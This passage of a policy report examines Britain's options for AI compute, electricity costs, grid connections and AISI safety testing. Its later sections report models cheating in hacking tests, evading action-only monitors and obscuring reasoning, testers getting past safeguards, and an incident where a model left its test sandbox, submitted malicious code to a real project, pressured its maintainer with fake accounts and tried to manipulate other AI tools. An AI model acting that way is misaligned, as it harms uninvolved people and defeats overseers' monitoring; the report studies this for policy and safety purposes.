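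The chips exist, too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, so 190,000 H100s would be little more than 1 per cent of the total. Finding that many idle and wired together in one place would be harder, but the British government could probably still buy one frontier-sized training run if it were determined to.

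Britain would be unlikely to get a frontier model by paying for a single large training run. Epoch AI found that laboratories use most of their research compute on experiments rather than final training runs, and a newcomer that skipped the experiments would be risking a billion pounds on an untested design. Even if the run succeeded, competitors might overtake the model within months, and Britain would need several times as much compute for the next one. The right to build frontier AI is therefore worth most to Britain if it can share the cost with other countries, or if it has a company whose customers will pay for later models.

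### Private data centres

Private companies have promised Britain far more compute than the government has. In 2025 the government counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over twelve months, most of which must have been plans, because nobody builds that much in a year. Hazell, who works on Isambard-AI, lists several more pledges from London Tech Week in June 2026:

- AMD, an American chip designer, promised up to £2 billion over five years.
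- Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, promised about £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027.
- BT and Nscale, both British, are building data centres at three existing BT sites.

Only Nebius's pledge comes with a size and a date. If its data centres get as much computing out of each megawatt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, the 65 megawatts it has pledged would equal about 60,000 H100s, or 11 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. One customer renting all of it could train a leading model of 2026 in ten or eleven months. But pledges can shrink or lapse, and whether they survive depends heavily on electricity and grid connections, as with Stargate UK, OpenAI's planned data centres in Britain.

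It is surprisingly hard to find out how much private compute is already running. A report for the government by the consultancy Technopolis estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, according to Salmon. That would keep about four million H100s running continuously, more than twice OpenAI's fleet. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply only 48 million. The estimate is wrong, probably by a factor of about a hundred, and ministers should not plan around it.

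If the data centres are built in Britain, they will be subject to British law, so ministers will be able to tax, inspect and regulate them. In an emergency, ministers could even requisition them under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless renewed, and a frontier training run takes longer than that.

A data centre's owner still decides who uses its machines. A foreign laboratory may have rented them for years ahead, leaving Britain unable to use the computing power it hosts. The owner must also obey its own government. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the models also disappeared from the big cloud services, Hazell reported, and having a data centre nearby would not have helped. In SC Media UK's article, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said that a business that runs its systems at home has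 "operational sovereignty" but lacks "strategic sovereignty" if the best models belong to companies in another country.

British ownership helps with some of this, because ministers can put pressure on BT that they cannot put on Amazon. But BT and Nscale still have to buy chips.

### American chips

Every large AIRR machine so far runs on American-designed processors: NVIDIA's in Isambard-AI, Intel's in Dawn and AMD's in Zenith. The government gave the same chip counts for Isambard-AI and Dawn in an April 2026 written answer (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) as it had at the AIRR's launch the previous July. The general-purpose half of each Isambard-AI chip uses designs from the British company Arm, but NVIDIA designed the half that does most of the computation in training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it.

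American export controls on AI chips have mainly targeted China and countries that might pass chips on to it, and British buyers have not normally needed a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and put Britain and 17 other allies in the top tier, which would have faced almost no limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. This did not reduce Britain's access to chips, but that access still depends on American policy, which any administration can change without Britain's agreement.

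An American ban on chip sales would hurt Britain more slowly than a ban on models. A model in the cloud could be cut off the same day, whereas chips Britain has already bought would keep working. Isambard-AI's planned life is five or six years, although spare parts and software updates would become a problem well before the end. Britain would have some time to negotiate or find other suppliers, but it could not catch up in that time, because each new frontier model takes more chips to train than the last.

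Even if Britain never signed away its right to build frontier AI, the US could remove most of that right's practical value by refusing export licences for chips. It has little reason to do that to an ally now, but British negotiators who threatened to build a model alone would need American chips to carry out the threat.

### Do better algorithms close the gap?

The number of chips Britain has may be the wrong measure. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and Britain has plenty of people who are good at that. In three weeks, Isambard-AI could supply all the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 trained on more data than any other model at the time but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

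Good algorithms would let Britain train useful models, but they are less likely to get it to the frontier, because the leading laboratories also have good algorithms and can apply them to hundreds of times as many chips. Finding good algorithms also takes compute. Companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments", Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, to learn which training recipes work best. With fewer chips, British researchers would wait much longer than those at the leading laboratories to find out whether an idea works at scale.

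Open-weight models are a better answer. Someone else has already paid to train them, and Britain could adapt one to its own needs by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen data. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the original compute, which Isambard-AI could easily supply. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

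A model half a year behind the frontier would be good enough for most hospitals, councils and banks. The delay would matter much more in cyber defence, where an attacker with the newest model may find a flaw that the defender's older model misses. Britain would also depend on Chinese and other foreign developers continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, Britain could keep the models it had, but those models would fall further behind every month.

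Britain can already run open-weight models on its own machines, and these trail the frontier by six or seven months. Privileged access to an American model would have to be worth more to Britain than a lead of those few months, after allowing for the chance that Washington cuts it off. If the treaty counted fine-tuning an open-weight model as building one, Britain would also be giving up its best fallback.

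## What do electricity prices and the grid add to the cost?

A British developer with the money and the chips would still need a great deal of electricity, and British businesses pay more for it than most of their competitors abroad. The UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) reports that the average manufacturer paid 17.47p a kilowatt-hour (about £175 a megawatt-hour) in the first three months of 2026, excluding the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy. The average across all businesses and public bodies was £241 a megawatt-hour, including the levy. These prices mostly predate the Middle East conflict that raised oil prices in the spring, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported in October that British energy bills had kept rising.

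No official table compares Britain with all the relevant countries. In the 2025 edition of *Quarterly Energy Prices*, Britain had the highest industrial price of 25 developed countries in 2024, but the United States and Norway had supplied no figures. The closest available prices come from separate sources. The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices for businesses drop, but Nordic nations see sharp rises* (2026) gives official European figures for fairly small business users. EUROMETAL's *UK steel industry faces higher power costs than European rivals* (2026) gives a forecast by UK Steel, a trade body that lobbies for cheaper power. The US government's average industrial price for 2024 was a little over 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the price has risen somewhat since.

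| Country | £ per megawatt-hour | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 175 | Average manufacturer, early 2026 |
| Denmark | 113 | Business using 500 to 2,000 megawatt-hours a year, first half of 2026 |
| Sweden | 104 | The same |
| Finland | 78 | The same |
| United States | 61 | Average industrial user, 2024 |
| Britain | 91 | Steelmaker, forecast for 2026/27 |
| Germany | 79 | The same |
| France | 61 | The same |

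(These conversions assume 87p to the euro and 75p to the dollar.)

These prices only approximate what a large AI data centre would pay. It would probably pay less than the average British manufacturer, because very large users can buy at close to the wholesale price. It would pay more than a British steelmaker, because the government spares steelmakers most of the levies and network charges that data centres pay. The ranking is more reliable than the individual figures. France was the fourth cheapest of 15 western European countries for medium-sized business users in late 2025, and Britain was the most expensive. Civitas, a London think tank, estimates that manufacturers' energy would cost 31 per cent as much on American terms as it does in Britain, which is close to the ratio in the table.

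### Why the British price is high

Gas is a large part of the reason electricity is expensive in Britain. In the wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them, and in Britain that is usually a gas plant. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* found that gas produced 43 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2021 but set the price 97 per cent of the time. In France, which has many nuclear reactors, gas set the price 7 per cent of the time. Britain has built a lot of wind and solar power since then, so gas probably sets the price less often now.

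In late 2025, British businesses paid slightly less for gas than the western European median. Britain's high electricity prices therefore come from how often gas sets the price of electricity, and from the other charges on the bill.

Network charges pay for pylons, cables and substations, and for keeping supply and demand in balance. Scottish wind farms often produce more electricity than the lines to England can carry. The system operator then pays them to switch off and pays gas plants further south to switch on, and customers pay for both.

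Policy levies fund older subsidies for renewable power, among other things. Deloitte put the main ones at about 10 per cent of an industrial bill and found that Germany, France and the Netherlands exempt more of their industry. In *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest*, David Turver, a blogger who opposes the net-zero target, blames climate policy rather than gas. He has a point, since Britain has ordinary gas prices but the highest electricity prices, so other costs must contribute. But abolishing the main levies would cut the bill by only about a tenth, leaving the British price far above the American one.

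### One gigawatt for a year

The largest AI sites now under construction draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. Running one all year takes:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million megawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours

So each £10 difference in the price of a megawatt-hour costs about £88 million a year.

| Comparison | Gap per megawatt-hour | Extra cost in Britain per year |
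|---|---|---|
| British manufacturers and American industry | £114 | £1 billion |
| British manufacturers and Finnish businesses | £97 | £850 million |
| British and French steelmakers | £30 | £260 million |

The chips cost far more than this billion pounds a year. Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to NVIDIA. That is roughly £26 billion for chips and related equipment, and £15 billion for everything else. Huang has an interest in making high spending seem normal, but Isambard-AI cost over £200 million for just under 5 megawatts, which is also about £40 billion a gigawatt.

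If the chips last five years and the rest lasts fifteen, the site costs a little over £6 billion a year, excluding electricity. Power would add about £1.5 billion at the British manufacturers' price and £0.5 billion at the American one, so the site would cost about 15 per cent more to run in Britain than in America. The difference would be smaller if the owner negotiated a better electricity price or had to pay interest on its investment.

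For a single model the difference is smaller still. The 190,000 H100 processors that could train a leading 2026 model in 100 days would draw about 200 megawatts. Paying British rather than American electricity prices would add about £55 million to a rental bill of up to £1 billion, which would not deter a government willing to pay that bill.

Waiting for a grid connection costs more than high electricity prices do. A gigawatt's worth of chips with no electricity would lose about £5 billion of their value every year, five times the largest price gap in the table. No sensible company would buy the chips before it had a connection. It would build in another country, and Britain would get neither the data centre nor the tax. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, reported in October that Nscale, which was to build data centres for OpenAI, faced a delay of years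 on what was billed as Britain's largest AI supercomputer because the grid could not supply enough power.

### Joining the queue

A developer that wants hundreds of megawatts usually has to connect to the high-voltage transmission network. It applies to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and balances the grid. NESO studies whether existing lines can carry the extra load, then offers a place to connect and a date. If the developer accepts, the network company builds whatever is missing. This may include a substation or many miles of new line, which need separate planning permission. Smaller sites apply to the regional company that runs the local wires, but a large enough one can still require a study of the national network.

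Projects can wait up to eight years for a grid connection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of sites waiting to draw power grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts. Data centres account for about 73 gigawatts of that, according to *Curate* (2026) by the energy regulator Ofgem, while all of Great Britain used 45 gigawatts at its winter peak. Only about 2 gigawatts of data centres have a connection so far, according to Anthony's *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (GridteamAI, 2026).

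Most of the 73 gigawatts in the queue will never be built. Ofgem estimates that building it all would cost £693 billion, or £9.5 million a megawatt, which is too low to include AI chips. The four biggest American technology companies together planned to spend about £490 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. But a place in the queue costs very little, and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. A property developer can therefore apply for many sites, sell one to a technology company, and still make a profit. At least 9 gigawatts of the queue began as applications for battery projects, which their owners later switched to data centres.

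These speculative projects delay the real ones, since network planners have to allow for both. NESO has already cut the separate queue of power stations and batteries from more than 700 gigawatts to 283 by favouring projects that were ready to build and that the country needed. But Anthony at GridteamAI's *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (2026) reports that 210 of the 340 projects with a protected date will have the date or the connection point changed. Data centres faced an easier test, because they had to show that they were ready but not that they were needed.

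In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that data centres above 40 megawatts pay a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt to hold a place in the queue for a grid connection. A gigawatt site would pay about £240 million to £710 million. Developers would get the deposit back once the site was connected and lose it if the project failed. They would also have to prove at set stages that they had a credible customer, enough funding, and orders for the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive. In *Pay to Stay* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May expects the plan to become "an outright cull" of projects.

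The fee should suit a serious frontier developer, which can afford it and would gain from a shorter queue. It would be harder on a British start-up that had not yet raised its money. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026, and ministers have separately consulted on legal powers to pick out strategically important projects. Even if both reforms go through, they will only decide who gets the existing capacity first, and someone will still have to build the lines.

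Britain would still face this queue if it promised not to train frontier models in return for privileged access to American ones, because running those models in Britain would take much of the same electricity.

### AI Growth Zones

The government is using AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with power and planning, to get round the queue for grid connections. In a November 2025 ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, it promised the zones priority for grid connections and developers the right to build their own high-voltage lines. It also promised simpler planning rules in England and an initial £5 million per site for local communities. In some regions, data centres in the zones will get cheaper electricity from April 2027, with a review in 2030, according to Mondaq's *AI growth zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*.

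By January 2026 the government had named five zones.

| Zone | Named | Maximum discount per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | None announced |
| North East England | September 2025 | £14 |
| North Wales | November 2025 | None announced |
| South Wales | November 2025 | None announced |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | January 2026 | £24 |

Cumbria would qualify for a £16 discount but was not among the five. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains that the discounts vary by location because the government means them to match what the grid saves when a data centre uses power that would otherwise be stuck behind a bottleneck. If ministers set the discounts correctly, other customers should not have to pay for them.

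At the full Scottish rate, a gigawatt site would save £210 million a year, about a fifth of the largest gap with America. The government estimates that a 500-megawatt data centre could save £80 million a year and connect to the grid five years sooner, according to Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*. For a frontier developer, the earlier connection would be worth much more than the £80 million.

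It is harder to say how much power the zones have today. Applicants had to show a route to at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and the government said that Culham would start at 100 megawatts, but these figures are plans. The whole country has about 2 gigawatts of data centres connected, most of them outside the zones, so the five zones together can't yet be drawing much.

Ministers said in 2025 that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion of investment. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption established that this was an estimate of what it would cost to use all the site's electricity, and that nobody had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region had planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell advised on Spotlight's report and is not neutral,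 but the account of the £20 billion comes from the government's own reply to the request.

Spotlight's larger complaint is that ministers planned the zones with the industry and left out local residents. Businesses made up 79 per cent of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Opposition has so far been mostly local. Residents of Potters Bar in Hertfordshire campaigned against a data centre on green-belt farmland, and environmental groups went to court over the approval of another at Iver in Buckinghamshire. Ministers can overrule a council, but a court case can easily delay a project by a year. Koopman (2026) reported in *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved* that Ofgem worries new data centres could hold up investment in the grid.

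### Stargate UK

Stargate UK was supposed to show that the zones worked. OpenAI announced it with NVIDIA and Nscale in September 2025 as the British branch of its programme of giant data centres. It was to have several sites, including Cobalt Park in the North East zone. OpenAI committed to less than the headlines suggested. It said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time.

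On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It told Bloomberg that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but gave no date. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified the regulation as British copyright rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also attributed the pause to OpenAI cutting back its spending plans before selling shares to the public.

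The energy explanation is true but incomplete. Modern AI chips draw about 2 kilowatts each with their cooling, so 31,000 of them would need around 60 megawatts. At the widest price gap with America, running them in the UK would add about £60 million a year, or about £16 million for the first 8,000. OpenAI could easily have covered that from its £37 billion computing budget for 2026, but it had little reason to when it could put the same chips somewhere cheaper.

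Copyright is a less convincing reason for the pause. British law makes it risky to train a model in Britain on other people's work without permission, but OpenAI had presented Stargate UK mainly as a place to run its models for British customers. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties might explain the decision, and a company short of cash will generally cut its least essential sites first. If that is what happened, cheaper electricity alone would not have prevented the pause.

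The episode gives a British government weighing a treaty reason to be wary of accepting data centres as compensation. OpenAI had promised only to "explore" an investment, and it dropped that promise without penalty.

### When could wind or nuclear power help?

Scottish wind could help first because the turbines are already there. A data centre in Lanarkshire that has a building and a grid connection by April 2027 could then buy, at a discount, power that the grid operator now pays wind farms not to produce. Several developers want to do this, including Apatura, which has planned a 550-megawatt site with 650 megawatts of batteries at the old Ravenscraig steelworks, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland's AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans*. Batteries can cover a windless evening but not a windless week, so the site would often run on the same gas-priced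 electricity as everyone else.

The surplus may not last either. Two undersea cables due in 2029 should carry about 4 gigawatts of Scottish power to England. That would benefit the country as a whole but weaken the case for the discount just before the 2030 review. A developer planning to run a building for fifteen years can't count on £24 a megawatt-hour beyond the first few.

Nuclear power suits data centres better because reactors run day and night, but it will take much longer. EDF, the French state energy company, expects the first reactor at Hinkley Point C in Somerset to start up around 2030, after many delays, and several older stations are due to close at about the same time. Sizewell C in Suffolk should follow in the late 2030s. The most promising site for pairing the two is Wylfa on Anglesey, inside the North Wales zone, where the government plans three small Rolls-Royce reactors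 with a combined output of about 1.4 gigawatts. It aims to have them running in the mid-2030s, but Rolls-Royce has not yet built a reactor of this design.

New nuclear power would also be expensive. The government guaranteed Hinkley a price now worth around £130 a megawatt-hour before network charges, twice the total price American industry pays. With more reactors, gas would set the wholesale price less often, as in France, but France built most of its reactors decades ago and has largely paid for them.

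If Britain promised in 2027 not to host frontier training for ten years, it would give up very little until about 2030, because hardly any gigawatt site could get a grid connection before then. It would start to give up more in the 2030s, when the new lines and reactors could make such a site possible and Britain would still be bound.

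## Does safety testing give Britain leverage without a frontier model?

Testing a frontier model takes far less compute and electricity than training one, so Britain can do it without waiting for new power lines. AISI has been testing other countries' models since 2023. Its supporters argue that this gives Britain leverage, or some power to get developers and other governments to do things they otherwise wouldn't. If they are right, that leverage matters a lot to any bargain, because Britain could probably keep testing after promising not to build frontier AI.

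AISI is well funded for a government tester, but its budget is tiny beside those of the companies it tests. Rishi Sunak's government launched its forerunner, a taskforce, with £100 million. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced plans for an office in San Francisco, and by December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, though both figures may have changed since. DeepMind's British company spent about 15 times that budget on staff in 2024, and OpenAI spends the same amount as AISI's annual budget on compute roughly every 16 hours.

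AISI is part of a government department and was not set up by an Act of Parliament, so ministers can move or shrink it without a vote. In early December its website still placed it in the science department, which Burnham abolished in July. AISI has no power to demand access to a model, enter a laboratory or delay a launch, and relies on voluntary agreements. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

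In return, the developers get free work from skilled attackers. AISI also argues that a state tester can use national security expertise that private testers lack, such as knowledge of how hostile governments operate. Developers can tell customers that a government has examined their models, and they stay on good terms with a government that might one day regulate them.

### How a test runs

AISI chooses to test models that it expects to match or beat the best available. The developer usually keeps the model's weights on its own computers and lets the testers use the model over the internet. For hacking tests, the developer may let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

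The testers connect the model to software tools so that it can work as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. They put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and give it a task and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They run the task several times because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. Then they read the transcripts, partly with automated tools, to see how the model got its results, because a high score can be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them.

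### What the tests found

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles. A year earlier, no model could solve any puzzle at that level.

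The simulated network was an easier target than a well-run company would be, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model finished three times, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That rise alone could easily be luck, but the newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete. Anthropic had therefore probably made the model considerably more dangerous without launching a new one.

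AISI's most worrying results, published in December 2026, concern whether developers can catch a model misbehaving. Companies often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have more control over what the reasoning shows. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

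AISI found this by tracking models through its pre-release tests. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work because the public versions of many models show only a summary of the chain of thought. This is probably the best argument that testing gives Britain knowledge it couldn't buy as an ordinary customer.

### Has AISI changed what developers do?

AISI's testing has changed some companies' safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic said that AISI and its American counterpart had got past its filters by disguising harmful requests, and that it had restructured the safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. At about the same time, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its defences against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. These claims are believable, although both companies were describing work that made them look responsible.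 AISI's testers are good at finding such weaknesses, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated method for breaking through even the best-defended systems.

AISI is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. Developers have fixed vulnerabilities that AISI found, which shows that its testing is useful, but they already had good reason to fix them before an attacker found them. AISI would have leverage if its requests could get developers to do things they would otherwise avoid.

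### The argument for leverage

Britain could gain leverage from safety testing without training a frontier model of its own. A developer selling a powerful model needs governments and large customers to believe that it is safe, and they have little reason to take the company's word for it. They need an outside tester with skilled staff, access to secret intelligence and no financial interest in the result, and very few organisations qualify. One that does will see new models before the public and learn what is coming. Developers will listen when it asks for changes because they want its good opinion, and other governments will want its advice when they write rules.

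There is real demand for outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with contributors from METR (an American testing organisation), Oxford and Stanford among others, says that auditing is needed because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. But this is a need of outsiders, and a developer that skips AISI's test breaks no law and, as far as anyone can tell, loses no sales, whereas AISI loses the access its work depends on. Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, and Britain had no way to stop it.

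Developers also decide how long testers have with a model, and testers given less time will miss problems they would otherwise have found. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now have far less time with models before release. It adds that soaring compute costs are also making their work harder.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. The European Union has legal powers to demand access, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI has avoided that role. In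 October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", only to help develop good practice that might later inform formal standards.

Britain has to choose between voluntary testing and testing required by law. The voluntary approach has won AISI a lot of cooperation, but only for as long as developers find it convenient. A law would give AISI the right to test models sold in Britain. Even then, a developer that disliked the terms could launch elsewhere first, and British customers would probably complain to ministers before they complained to the developer.

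### Who else could do the testing?

The most obvious substitute for Britain's AISI is CAISI, the American government's testing centre, now renamed CAISSI. AISI signed a partnership with it in April 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and the two jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than the American centre, TNW reported. But Congress could narrow that gap with more funding. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

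Washington also has far more power over American companies than London does. A June executive order invites them to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. Participation is voluntary, but RUSI points out that the government has since shown it can order companies to do what it had asked. A developer that has satisfied its own government gains much less from a second test in London.

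Concerns about the American centre's independence could help Britain. They arose after its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the White House steers the tests, a German bank or the Indian government has more reason to want a British opinion. American developers sell to such customers, so they might value that opinion too. The advantage is modest, though, and would disappear if foreigners came to see AISI as controlled by Downing Street.

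Private testers can also do much of the technical work. AISI has helped them by making Inspect, its testing software, available to anyone and by releasing more of its research tools in June 2026. Sharing these tools is good for safety, but it makes AISI easier to replace.

AI companies can also hire away AISI's staff. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but low for a frontier researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding in London, so an AISI researcher could get a large pay rise without leaving the city. Some people have moved the other way, including Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its first chief technology officer, who came from OpenAI. They joined partly because AISI had access to unreleased models, so losing that access would make it harder to keep good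 staff.

### What early knowledge has bought

AISI has much more influence over the British government than over AI companies in San Francisco. In September 2026, Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by AISI's directors, prompted Burnham's push for a Manchester Compact. Few officials anywhere can influence a prime minister on AI that quickly. Their warning was persuasive in large part because they had experience with unreleased models.

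Evidence of influence over developers is weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The companies evidently still value good relations with Britain. But "resources" may mean use of their own models, which would cost them far less to provide than the stated value, and there is no evidence that AISI's testing led to the deal.

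Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks even this leverage will fade, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW reported that he called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He may be wrong about the date, but AISI can do little about it, since American companies and their government decide whether it keeps its access.

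### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's filters off. The model had gone outside the simulation and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. It had also tried to trick other people's AI coding tools into running code for it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

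The challenge was part of a larger exercise in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI made several mistakes. It had long given models open internet access so they could download tools, and it did not reconsider this soon enough as the models became more capable. In some runs, its instructions misled the model into concluding that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task. AISI also did not monitor the test live, and it took up to three days to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. It contained the incident within an hour of noticing. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more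 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

This was a bad failure for an institute that asks companies to trust it with dangerous models. Any developer's security team would think harder about switching off filters for AISI again. But rival testers have done no better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by a private evaluation partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. One case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July. AISI's disclosure compares well, since it published its account within about a week of discovering the problem.

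The follow-up also showed AISI's strengths. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took Mythos 5's summary of its work, written just before the attack, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers explicitly told it not to. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A safety test made up only of questions would therefore miss much of the danger.

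Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full chains of thought of all the models they analysed. Anthropic shared findings with them and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside their work, so the relationship survived. Anthropic has not explained its decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, so it is unknown whether the incident contributed. OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6 Astra to test before release that month. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made this kind of attack more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI is evidently willing to publish results that embarrass a company it depends on, and its opinion would be worth little without that independence.

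### Could testers stay expert if Britain built nothing?

AISI has never trained a frontier model, and its testers mostly work on finished models, which they can access from anywhere. They don't need permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested one, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

Norway has no nuclear weapons, but scientists at NORSAR, a seismology institute there, have been detecting other countries' nuclear tests for more than fifty years, which is somewhat encouraging for Britain. But seismologists have an easier job than AI testers, because an underground explosion looks much the same now as it did in 1970, whereas a hacking test that no model can pass this year may be too easy by next spring. AI testers have to keep learning, and they learn a lot from people who have recently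 trained the best models.

Many of AISI's potential recruits work nearby at DeepMind and its rivals. Most would stay in Britain if a treaty banned only training runs there, but a ban on research would send many abroad and shrink AISI's supply of recruits within a few years.

Testers also increasingly need to see models before they are finished. AISI warned in October that risks now emerge during development, when a company is already using a model internally. British testers would need access to the developer's training process to study these risks, and no developer has to give it. They would also need to train and alter models themselves. In October 2026 AISI found that the protection gained by removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models may not survive further training. A carelessly written ban on building AI could make this sort of experiment illegal.

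### Testers as treaty inspectors

Britain could offer to supply some of the inspectors for an agreement to forgo frontier AI. How useful AISI would be depends on what the agreement limits.

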